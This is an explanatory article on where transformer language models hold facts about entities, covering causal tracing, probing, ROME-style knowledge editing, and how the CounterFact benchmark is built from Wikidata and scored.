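# Where transformer layers hold facts about entities: evidence from CounterFact and Wikidata

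## What does it mean for a model to hold a fact in a layer?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training on large amounts of text enables it to complete sentences about the world. For example, GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The model is a stack of layers, each with millions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. It has no separate list of landmarks and their cities. Researchers have tried to work out which layers hold a given fact. Many take their facts from CounterFact, a benchmark for testing edits to a model's facts, or from the public database Wikidata.

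A claim such as "the fact is at layer 15" can mean at least four things, and an experiment that supports one may not settle whether the others are true. Following the Space Needle sentence through the network helps show why.

### From the prompt to "Seattle"

GPT-2 XL is a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current language models. It first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which splits "The Space Needle" into "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". GPT-2 XL then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and adds information about the token's position. In Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta, each embedding has 4,096 numbers.

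From here on every token has its own running vector, known as the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $i$ is the token's position in the prompt and $l$ is the layer. The term $h_i^{(l-1)}$ is the token's vector after the previous layer. The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from attention, the part of a layer that copies information between tokens. Attention copies information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "le" can receive information from "Space" and "Need", but not the reverse. The last term, $m_i^{(l)}$, comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer), which transforms each token's vector separately. In GPT-2 XL the MLP works on the vector after attention has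 added to it, while in GPT-J attention and the MLP run in parallel.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the prompt's final token, "downtown", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Seattle" gets the highest. The building's name appears several tokens before "downtown", so attention must carry information from the name to the final token in one or more of the layers.

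The addition in the formula also makes "at layer 15" ambiguous. The vector $h^{(15)}$ is a running total of the embedding and everything that fifteen layers have added, so finding Seattle in it does not show that layer 15 added it. To show that, a researcher has to look at the layer's own contributions, $a^{(15)}$ and $m^{(15)}$.

### Storage, representation and retrieval

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model must produce the object. Much knowledge, such as how to tie a knot, does not fit this form, and research on locating facts mostly excludes it.

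A model can store, represent or retrieve a triple. It stores the triple in its weights, which stay the same whatever the prompt. It represents the triple in its activations, the vectors it computes for one particular prompt and then discards. Retrieval is the computation that uses the weights to produce that representation and then the answer. Storage and representation can each occur without the other. While the model continues a recipe for soup, its weights still store the city of the Space Needle, but probably no activation represents it. If a prompt mentions an invented tower in Seattle, the activations will represent the tower's city, although the weights store nothing about that tower.

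If weights store facts, the MLP is a natural place to look. It has about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read it as a memory. Leaving out some constants, an MLP computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The input $x$ is the token's vector. Each row $k_i$ of the first matrix is a key, and the product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when the input matches that key. The function $f$ typically sets negative matches to zero. Each row $v_i$ of the second matrix is a value, which the layer adds to its output in proportion to the match. On this reading, a layer could store the Space Needle's city as a key that matches the building's vector and a value that makes "Seattle" more likely. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable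 as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adopts this reading and puts the usual number of key-value pairs per layer at four times the length of the token vector.

Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 text fragments that best matched each key, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly superficial, such as fragments ending in the same word, while in higher layers they more often concerned a topic, such as television shows. The evidence on values is weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the word that followed the key's best-matching fragment in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower layers the rate was close to zero.

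None of this concerned facts about named entities, but the same experiments give a reason to doubt that each fact is stored in a single cell. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 pairs, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked token differed from the top-ranked token of every individual value. Meng and colleagues instead treat the whole second matrix of an MLP as one linear memory that maps many keys to many values, so a fact can be stored in the matrix without having a neuron to itself.

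### Language models as knowledge bases

Researchers compared language models to stores of facts before they searched for facts in particular layers. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) asked whether a language model could stand in for a database of triples. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it can fill the gap in a sentence that expresses it, such as "Dante was born in ___". They turned about 34,000 Wikidata triples into such sentences. BERT-large, a model that fills gaps instead of continuing text, ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time, averaged over 41 relations. A knowledge base they extracted automatically from Wikipedia reached 33.8%, with generous help in matching names. BERT-large reached 74.5% on relations that pair one subject with one object, such as a country and its capital.

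The definition concerns only behaviour, so a model could meet it by remembering the fact or, as Petroni and colleagues warned, by learning which words tend to occur together. Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021) argued in *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* that models could help people build knowledge bases but not replace them.

In a database, every query about the capital of France reads the same record. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether language models work this way by following 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. If the model kept a single record of each fact, then once it could produce a fact in one format, such as an open question, it should also be able to produce it in any other format it had learned to handle. In 47.9% of the cases they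 could test, the model did not do so when expected.

They then searched the related model OLMo-2-7B for small sets of components that supported one fact in one format. For facts about official languages, switching off such a set cut accuracy by 29% to 89% in that format, but by no more than 8% for the same fact in other formats. It is therefore risky to assume that a fact is held in only one place. An experiment that uses only sentence completions like "The Space Needle is in downtown" may miss the components that support the same fact in multiple-choice questions.

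### Four meanings of "the fact is at layer 15"

The number 15 comes from Meng and colleagues. Using causal tracing, which corrupts the subject's name and then restores single activations, they found a strong effect at layer 15 of GPT-2 XL, at the last token of the name. That is one kind of evidence among several:

| Meaning | What the researcher does | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict the city from activations at layer 15 | The probe gives the right city for landmarks outside its training set |
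| Necessary | Runs the normal prompt, but swaps in a layer-15 activation from a corrupted one | The model no longer answers "Seattle" |
| Sufficient | Runs a corrupted prompt, but restores the normal activation at layer 15 | The model answers "Seattle" again |
| Editable | Changes the weights of layer 15 | The model answers "Paris", and still places other landmarks correctly |

Papers do not always distinguish between these. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 186 claims about model internals from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence, often because of verbs like "encodes". Papers also differ somewhat on the second row. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat the swap as a test of necessity. Joshi and colleagues are stricter,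 holding that an average effect over many prompts does not establish that a particular answer would have failed without the component. Elhelo and colleagues use the looser sense but also test for specificity, since a component may be necessary for a fact only because it is necessary for nearly everything.

None of the four entails any of the others, and the Space Needle prompt is enough to show it.

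After the last layer, a probe might well read Seattle from the vector at "le", but that vector can no longer affect the model's answer. The model computes its answer from the vector at "downtown", and no attention remains to carry information there from "le". Corrupting the vector at "le", restoring it, or editing it to encode Paris would therefore leave the answer unchanged.

Something similar can happen in earlier layers. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted a simple linear probe to read people's birth years from layer 8 of Llama-2-7B. It had the lowest reading error of the methods they compared, though they measured this on the same people they had fitted it to. They then took the component of the activation that the probe reads and transplanted it from one person to another. This brought the model's answer for the decade of birth no closer to the second person's.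 Transplanting the component along another direction in the same layer, which they found by optimising for its effect on the answer, cut the error by about half. So layer 8 did contain a birth year that the model uses, but the probe was reading something else. Probes can even decode a property that is useless for a model's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence classifiers on data entirely in the past tense, where tense could not help, and probes still recovered the tense of new sentences about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Much of that information came from pretrained word embeddings.

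Before the first layer, the vector at "le" in "Space Needle" is just the embedding of those two letters plus a position. It is identical for every name with "le" in that place, so no probe can recover "Seattle" from it. The vector is still necessary for the answer if the model cannot recognise the building without this token. It is not sufficient, because restoring it does not bring the answer back while "Space" and "Need" are still corrupted. It is also a poor place for an edit, since a change to the embedding of "le" affects every other word that contains the token. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same structure in a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One component copies "Nobel" forward, and a neuron responds only to the two words together. Breaking the first component destroys the answer, but restoring it alone does not bring the answer back.

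Suppose that two layers both write Seattle into the residual stream and that either contribution is enough to produce the answer. Restoring either one recovers the answer, so each is sufficient, but neither is necessary because the other remains when one is removed. An edit that replaces Seattle with Paris in one layer may fail for the same reason. Real models do have this kind of redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components compensated for about 70% of what a disabled component had contributed, so removal experiments can make an important component look minor. A state can also be sufficient without containing the city. An early vector at "le" might identify only the building, with later layers supplying "Seattle". Restoring that vector would bring back the answer, even though a probe for cities would not detect Seattle in it.

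An edit can succeed in a layer that never stored the original fact. Editing is perhaps the easiest of the four to over-interpret, because a successful edit looks so much like finding where the fact is stored. Suppose a layer contributes nothing to the answer "Seattle" when the model is asked where the Space Needle is. The layer still adds its output to the residual stream, so new weights can make it push the answer strongly towards "Paris" whenever it receives the vector for the Space Needle.

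Hase and colleagues' results are consistent with this picture. They took 652 facts that GPT-J gets right and edited them with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that writes one new fact into one MLP layer. At every layer they tried except the last, the edits achieved on average more than 96% of the possible gain in the new answer's probability. These included layers where tracing did not place the fact. The exception is expected because ROME writes at the last token of the name, and nothing written there in the final layer can reach the end of the prompt. They suggest that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

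Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a harsher conclusion in a different setting, where the aim was to make a model more truthful in general. They compared edits to 16 attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) selected using probes with edits to 16 heads chosen at random from the model's 1,024. With a standard, fairly crude edit, the probe-selected heads gave better results. When Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location, the random heads often did just as well.

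## What do CounterFact and Wikidata contain, and what do they measure?

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test whether ROME, their editing method, changes a fact or only the model's response to one sentence. For example, an edit meant to make the model say the Space Needle is in Paris might fail when someone words the question differently, or it might make the model place every other Seattle building in Paris too. CounterFact checks for both problems, using facts recorded in Wikidata.

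### How a Wikidata triple becomes a CounterFact record

Wikidata is a database that volunteers maintain. Its entries for people, places and things are called items, and each has a unique identifier that begins with Q, such as Q3640 for Ankara. These identifiers distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Relations are called properties and have identifiers that begin with P. For example, P159 links an organisation to the location of its headquarters. A subject item, a property and an object item together make a triple, such as (Gazi University, headquarters, Ankara). A program can query Wikidata for every organisation with headquarters in Ankara.

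A language model needs a sentence to complete, not a triple. CounterFact takes both its triples and most of its wording from ParaRel, a collection of facts and paraphrased prompts that Elazar and colleagues published in 2021. ParaRel has several hand-written templates for each relation, with a gap for the subject. Any organisation's name can fill the gap in "___ is headquartered in". This is how record 1067, about Gazi University, comes together:

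| Part of the record | Example | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| True triple | (Gazi University, headquarters, Ankara) | ParaRel |
| False object | Glasgow | A weighted random draw from the objects in ParaRel's triples for the same relation |
| Edit prompt | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" | One ParaRel template |
| Two paraphrase prompts | "Gazi University is headquartered in" | Other templates for the same relation |
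| Ten neighbourhood prompts | "The headquarter of Turkish Red Crescent is located in" | A Wikidata query for other entities with headquarters in Ankara |
| Generation prompts | "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating" | Hand-written openings for each relation |
| Reference texts | Articles about organisations based in Glasgow | Wikipedia |

The editing method receives the edit prompt and the false object. After a successful edit, the model should place Gazi University in Glasgow however the question is worded, and should still place the Turkish Red Crescent in Ankara. The generation prompts contain no direct question about the city. The model writes freely from them, and a program compares the vocabulary of its text with that of the reference articles. A separate fluency measure falls when the text repeats itself. After one rival method made medicine Pierre Curie's field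 of work, the edited model wrote the word "medicine" many times in a row.

Meng and colleagues chose neighbours that share the true object because they expected such entities to have similar vectors inside the model, and so to be the most likely to be damaged by an imprecise edit. An older benchmark, zsRE, checks for damage with a randomly chosen unrelated question, which is a weak test. On GPT-2 XL, every editing method they tried scored between 23.2 and 24.9 on zsRE's unrelated questions, while scores on CounterFact's neighbours ranged from 5.5 to 75.4.

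CounterFact has 21,919 records about 20,391 subjects. It averages 645 records per relation, which implies about 34 relations, including native language, field of work and the sport someone plays. It has only 749 objects, or one for every 29 records. The neighbourhood prompts also repeat, since ten per record would make about 219,000 but the dataset has only 82,650 distinct ones. In the Gazi University record, two of the ten prompts are about the same bank, worded differently, so the ten are not independent checks.

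### The three scores

Write $o^c$ for the true object, $o^*$ for the false one, and $P$ for the edited model's probabilities. CounterFact's main scores are percentages of cases that pass a comparison:

- The efficacy score (ES) is the share of edit prompts where $P(o^*) > P(o^c)$.
- The paraphrase score (PS) is the share of paraphrase prompts where $P(o^*) > P(o^c)$.
- The neighbourhood score (NS) is the share of neighbourhood prompts where $P(o^c) > P(o^*)$.

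The overall score is their harmonic mean. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, over 7,500 records, the three scores are 100.0, 96.4 and 75.4, so

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{100.0}+\frac{1}{96.4}+\frac{1}{75.4}} = \frac{3}{0.01000+0.01037+0.01326} \approx 89.2$$

An ordinary average would give 90.6, which is not very different. The harmonic mean matters when a method fails one of the tests badly, as other results from Meng and colleagues show:

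| GPT-2 XL | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Knowledge Editor, trained on CounterFact | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 | 18.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Knowledge Editor trains a second network to predict which weight changes will produce an edit. The edit succeeds in almost every case, but the edited model also gives the new object for neighbouring subjects. An ordinary average of its scores would still be 67.5.

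Efficacy compares the probabilities a model gives to two objects, such as the true location of Gazi University and the false one, Glasgow. The unedited GPT-2 XL scores 22.2 because it already gave the false object a higher probability in 22.2% of records. CounterFact was built without checking whether the model had learned the true facts, and many of its subjects are obscure. When a model has learned little about a subject, it may give the higher probability to whichever object is the more common word.

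The score for neighbours also has to be compared with its value before editing. The unedited model gives the true object a higher probability than the new one only 78.1% of the time, so an editing method that did no damage would score about 78, not 100. ROME scores 75.4, a loss of less than three points.

### Why beating one alternative is not the same as being the answer

Suppose a model is asked where the Turkish Red Crescent has its headquarters, and it gives Istanbul a probability of 30%, Ankara 2% and Glasgow 1%. The prompt passes the neighbourhood test because Ankara has a higher probability than Glasgow, although the model would answer "Istanbul".

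On the edit prompts, which measure efficacy, Meng and colleagues report that the new object is more probable than the true one by an average of 97.9 percentage points after a ROME edit, so it must be the model's answer nearly every time. On the neighbourhood prompts, the true object is more probable by an average of only 4.2 points after the edit and 5.0 before it, which suggests that the model often expected neither object.

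Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, measured the difference on a version of CounterFact. Unedited GPT-2 XL gave the true object a higher probability than the false one in 77.8% of neighbourhood prompts, but produced exactly the expected answer in only 10.5%. Exact matching is too strict, since it would mark "MIT" wrong where the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". So they also used another language model to check whether answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a newer model from Meta, agreed with the dataset. In 49% of 2,000 cases they did not, yet Llama still passed the neighbourhood test in 81.2% of those cases by giving the true object a higher probability than the false one.

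This makes the score insensitive to damage. Liu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL repeatedly, each time weakening the procedure's protection of other facts. At one fairly mild setting, the neighbourhood score fell only from 77.8 to 77.7, but the model's most probable next token changed in 22.4% of the prompts. At the weakest protection they tried, the score was still 68.4, and the top token had changed in 42.1%. A different next token need not mean a different fact, because the model can produce "the" or "central" before naming the same city. Still, with so many tokens changing, a stable score is weak evidence that the neighbouring facts are intact.

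### Harder tests of the same edits

CounterFact presents each neighbourhood prompt by itself. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) introduces CounterFact+, which adds a sentence stating the edited fact before each of these prompts. For an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the model first reads that Darrieux's mother tongue is English and then must complete "The native language of Montesquieu is". This change lowers ROME's neighbourhood score on GPT-2 XL from 0.76 to 0.14.

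The edit doesn't cause all of that fall. The unedited model also drops, from 0.78 to 0.52, probably because language models tend to repeat words they have just read. But ROME loses 0.62 and the unedited model 0.26, so the edit must account for much of the difference. The pattern is the same in the larger GPT-J, where ROME falls from 0.79 to 0.33 and the unedited model from 0.83 to 0.63. In another example, the researchers edited a smaller GPT-2 to place the Louvre in Rome. Once a prompt had mentioned the Louvre, the model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The edit seems to have made "Rome" a likely word after any mention of the Louvre, rather than changing only the museum's location.

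*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, an earlier paper from the group behind the study of neighbourhood scores, reports a similar result. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to make English Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, then asked them to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The models confidently answered "English". All nine editing methods they tested failed on negated prompts like this one, across four datasets. Language models often handle negation poorly even without an edit, so the methods may not be the only cause of these failures. The same paper also reports a large drop in performance when the models had to judge whether a statement of the new fact was true or false, a test where repeating the new object does not help.

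CounterFact has no prompts for the other facts that an edit ought to change. When Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, he also changes league and country of residence. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark of about 5,000 edits, RippleEdits, to test for such consequences. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, and six kinds of question follow from it:

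- Does the new sibling now have Prince as a sibling?
- Can the model give the profession of Prince's siblings, including the new one?
- Does the new sibling appear when the prompt asks about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince?
- Does the edit carry over to his full name, Prince Rogers Nelson?
- Is Tyka Nelson still his sister?
- Is his mother still the same person?

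Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods could change the target fact, but they did poorly on most of the six criteria. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results. The failures are consistent with Elhelo and colleagues' evidence that models do not store each fact in a single record, although the edits may also have missed a record that does exist. Meng and colleagues had already noticed a simple case, in which an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not carry over to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a separate edit.

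RippleEdits averages scores only over edits that pass an initial check, so a method that fails on the harder facts could look better than it should, because those facts drop out of its average. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran 100 RippleEdits edits on several models, including some that generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. The scores were averaged over 18 to 99 edits, depending on the condition.

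The usual scoring procedure also makes edits look more reliable than they are in use. When an answer has several tokens, many evaluations give the model the correct earlier tokens while testing the later ones (teacher forcing), and ignore anything beyond the length of the expected answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) let edited models generate answers and stop on their own, then used a language model to grade the results. Across six editing methods and three models, average success on CounterFact's edit prompts fell from 96.5% to 55.7%. A slightly revised ROME did better than most, falling from 99.6% to 83.6% on Llama-2-7b-chat.

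Some of this decline occurred because edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. On a set of 3,000 questions from other sources, ROME's success rate with Llama-3-8b was 95.4% when the evaluation cut the answer off at the expected length and 47.8% when the model generated text until it stopped on its own. Both figures matter to someone who wants to use an edited model, but the failure to stop is mostly irrelevant to whether a layer can supply a fact.

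The paraphrase results are more relevant to that question. Yang and colleagues found that, even with teacher forcing, ROME scored 45.2% on CounterFact's paraphrases for Llama-2-7b-chat, far below the 96.4% that Meng and colleagues found for GPT-2 XL. The two studies used different measures as well as different models. Yang and colleagues measured the share of the new object's tokens that were the model's top prediction, while the original score required only that the new object be more probable than the old one.

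### Turning an editing test into a set of known facts

A study that makes no edits can ignore most of these problems. It needs prompts with known answers, and CounterFact has thousands, but it doesn't need the false objects or neighbourhood prompts. Because a given model gets many of the facts wrong, researchers usually run the prompts first and keep only those that the model completes correctly, since it makes little sense to ask which layer retrieves "Ankara" if the model outputs "Istanbul".

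This filter removes most of the data. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) uses facts that Llama models recall correctly to study how the models combine the tokens of a name. The filter left 5,063 CounterFact prompts for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b, about a quarter of the number of records. To get more facts, the paper adds Wikidata pairs that link albums, films and series to their creators, filtered in the same way. These bring the totals to 12,135 and 13,995, so more than half of the facts for each model come from Wikidata.

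The remaining facts are not a random sample. They probably favour subjects that appear often in the training text, so results for them may not hold for facts that the model has barely learned. A different set of facts also remains for each model. If two models seem to retrieve facts at different depths, part of the reason could be that the researchers tested them on different facts. A correct completion does not prove that the model remembers the fact, because it can sometimes guess the answer from the subject's name, as when a French-sounding name suggests that a person's mother tongue is French.

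Some researchers use separate datasets for editing and for locating facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) studied a language model that has no attention layers. They tested edits on the first 2,000 CounterFact records. For tracing, they used 400 facts that the model predicted correctly, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, from the Relations dataset released by Hernandez and colleagues in 2023. Meng and colleagues also used a separate sample of 1,000 factual statements for tracing.

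Wikidata is the source of several other collections. Petroni and colleagues took their triples from T-REx, which matches Wikidata triples with Wikipedia passages that express them. PopQA (Mallen and colleagues, 2022) contains questions about entities and lists alternative names for each answer. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) took 200 popular entities from PopQA, including countries, cities and famous people, and looked for single neurons that respond to one entity.

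Yona and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 262 questions about 131 of these entities. Although the entities are famous, the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens for only 109 questions (41.6%). The researchers kept those 109 for the experiment in which they tried to restore facts by switching on a neuron.

### Where triples and sentences disagree

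Wikidata's identifiers remove ambiguities that come back when a template turns a triple into English. In CounterFact's record 1178, the edit prompt is about what the musician Frank Jakobsen plays, and the false object is "pastoral". Wikidata identifies this as a kind of music, but the prompt does not. After the edit, GPT-2 XL wrote about Jakobsen's pastoral novels, and GPT-J described him grazing livestock in meadows. Both models had picked up the new word but not its intended sense, which only the database records. A study that looks for the layer where "pastoral" appears would have the same problem, because the activations may represent a landscape rather than a kind of music.

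Many relations also have more than one correct object. Cohen and colleagues separate relations with one answer, such as date of birth, from those that can have several, such as sibling and occupation. CounterFact gives one true object per record for every relation. One of its edits makes Shanghai the twin city of Tirana, but a city can have many twins. If a model named a real twin other than the one listed, the filter for known facts would discard the record even though the answer is correct. PopQA's lists of alternative names cover variants such as "MIT", but a different correct answer needs its own entry.

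Facts also go out of date. A model trained before a footballer's transfer will name the old club, which is correct according to a dataset older than the transfer but an error according to a newer one. RippleEdits includes triples that Wikidata editors changed within 250 days after July 2022, which serve as realistic corrections for models with older training data. CounterFact's prompts have no dates, so a recent model's answer may differ from CounterFact's only because the fact has changed.

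Most of these tests work best when the object is a single token, because the model's next-token probabilities then cover the whole answer. For longer names, scoring only the first token, as Yona and colleagues did, cannot distinguish "United States" from "United Kingdom" if both begin with "United". Scoring every token under teacher forcing avoids this but can inflate the score. As the 2026 paper on neighbourhood scores points out, once "Massachusetts" is in the context, the model may well predict "Institute of Technology" whoever the question is about. The later tokens then add to the score without showing that the model holds any information about the subject.

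## Which layers bring back a fact after its subject is corrupted?

Researchers can take facts that a model completes correctly, scramble the subject's name inside the model, and see which activations restore the correct answer when copied back from the original run. Meng and colleagues introduced this method, causal tracing, in the same paper as CounterFact and ROME, and used it to choose the layer that ROME edits. It is a form of activation patching, the general term for copying an activation from one run of a model into another.

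### Three runs of one prompt

For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the procedure is as follows:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researcher notes the probability of "Seattle" and saves the vector at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The words "is in downtown" stay intact. The probability of "Seattle" usually falls.
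3. In the restored run, the name is noisy again, but at one token and one layer the researcher overwrites the vector with the saved clean one. Everything after that point proceeds as usual.
4. The researcher repeats the restored run for every token and layer, which gives a grid of probabilities.

The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings, so it hides most of the information in the original values. Meng and colleagues drew new noise ten times for each prompt.

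Two differences summarise the results. Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the correct object in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o]$ for its probability after restoring the vector at token $i$ and layer $l$. The total effect and the indirect effect are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

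The total effect is the damage the noise does, and the indirect effect is the part that restoring one clean vector repairs. Hase and colleagues give values for a similar prompt in GPT-J, "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one vector at "le" raised the probability to 0.600, its indirect effect would be 0.599, or about 65% of the total. Hase and colleagues report this fraction instead of the raw difference because it makes facts comparable when the noise damages some more than others.

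This tests sufficiency, as defined earlier. It does not change the weights, so it cannot show on its own where the model stores a fact.

### What the traces of GPT-2 XL showed

To collect known facts, Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL continue CounterFact's templates and kept the texts in which the correct object appeared before any other capitalised word. They traced 1,000 of these texts, chosen at random. The correct object's average probability was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. Some of the remaining 8.47% probably comes from the intact words, since "downtown" suggests an American city.

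Restoring a single vector had a strong effect at the final token of the prompt in the last layers, unsurprisingly, and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. At that subject token, the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 percentage points, at layer 15 of 48 (counting from 0). The average total effect was 18.6 points, so restoring that one vector recovered almost half of the probability lost to the corruption.

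The paper's appendix also gives an average probability of 15.0% after restoring the vector at about this layer. A gain of 8.7 points over 8.47% would make about 17%, not 15.0%, so it is safer to treat the gain and the 15.0% as separate measurements than to calculate one from the other.

The vector at layer 15 contains contributions from every layer up to that point, so we can't tell from the peak which of them supplied the useful information. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment separately for each layer's MLP and attention outputs. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs had an average effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the final token of the prompt, where its effect was strongest around layer 32. This is roughly what we would expect if MLPs add the city to the building's vector and attention later carries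 it to the end of the prompt.

If restoring the clean vector at "le" in layer 5 brings "Seattle" back, the vector may already contain the city, or later MLPs may supply it. To separate these possibilities, Meng and colleagues repeated the restoration with the MLP outputs at that token fixed to their values from the corrupted run, while attention worked normally. Clean vectors from the lowest layers now had almost no effect, but vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. The MLPs in between therefore seem to add something needed to produce the answer. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such difference between lower and higher layers.

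Freezing attention did not have the same result as freezing the MLPs. This comparison is important because the MLP result has two other possible explanations, and both would apply to attention too. First, a vector restored at layer 5 has 42 MLPs ahead of it and one restored at layer 40 has only seven, so freezing them all should weaken the effect of the lower one more, wherever the fact is stored. Second, the frozen MLPs still add outputs computed from a noisy name, which could push the model away from "Seattle".

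### From tracing to a hypothesis about storage

Meng and colleagues combined these results into the localised factual association hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each MLP in the middle layers takes in a vector that identifies the subject and outputs memorised properties of that subject. These outputs would add up over several layers, and attention in higher layers would copy the result to the end of the prompt. The hypothesis therefore locates a fact by component (the MLPs), depth (the middle layers) and token (the last one of the subject's name).

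The traces provide evidence about where the model recalls a fact. The idea that the same MLPs store the fact also relies on Geva and colleagues' interpretation of MLPs as key-value memories. The traces are consistent with that interpretation but don't establish it.

They further conjectured that a model could store any fact equally well in any middle MLP. They based this on a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues, which found that exchanging the order of a transformer's layers changes its behaviour very little. That study was about BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Tracing cannot test the conjecture directly, because it only shows what layers do with facts the model already stores. Meng and colleagues tested it by editing a single layer, which raises separate problems about what a successful edit proves.

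Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, traced the Space Needle prompt in Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers. Restoring the name's vectors brought "Seattle" back across a broad group of layers, with ups and downs but no clear trend. They take this as a sign that many layers hold noisy copies of similar information, which would fit the conjecture. The evidence is thin because it comes from one prompt and one sample of noise. They also tried five smaller models, but those gave "Seattle" almost no probability even in the clean run, so there was nothing to trace. A broad band also has a simpler explanation. The residual stream carries each vector forward to the next layer, so if restoring the clean vector at layer 10 is enough to bring back the answer, restoring it at layer 11 probably is too, even if neither layer added anything.

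### Ten layers at a time

The figures of 6.6 and 1.6 points come from restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP or attention layers at once, with each result plotted at the middle of its window. Meng and colleagues used these windows because restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer generally had a negligible effect. A clean vector from the residual stream includes everything that earlier layers have added at that token, but one clean MLP output is only a small addition to a total that is still corrupted.

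Using a window of ten layers makes the location less precise. The strongest window for MLPs was centred on layer 17 and covered layers 13 to 22, nearly a quarter of the network. If only layer 16 mattered, every window centred between layers 11 and 20 would include it, and the plot would show a raised band ten layers wide. Ten layers that each contributed a little would produce a similar plot.

Restoring a window of layers together can also make the peak taller. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored neighbouring MLPs in GPT-2 XL together and compared the effect with the sum of the effects of restoring each one alone. When they corrupted the subject with noise and measured the effect in probabilities, as in the original study, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five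 and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers still produced a peak at layer 15, but a fairly weak one.

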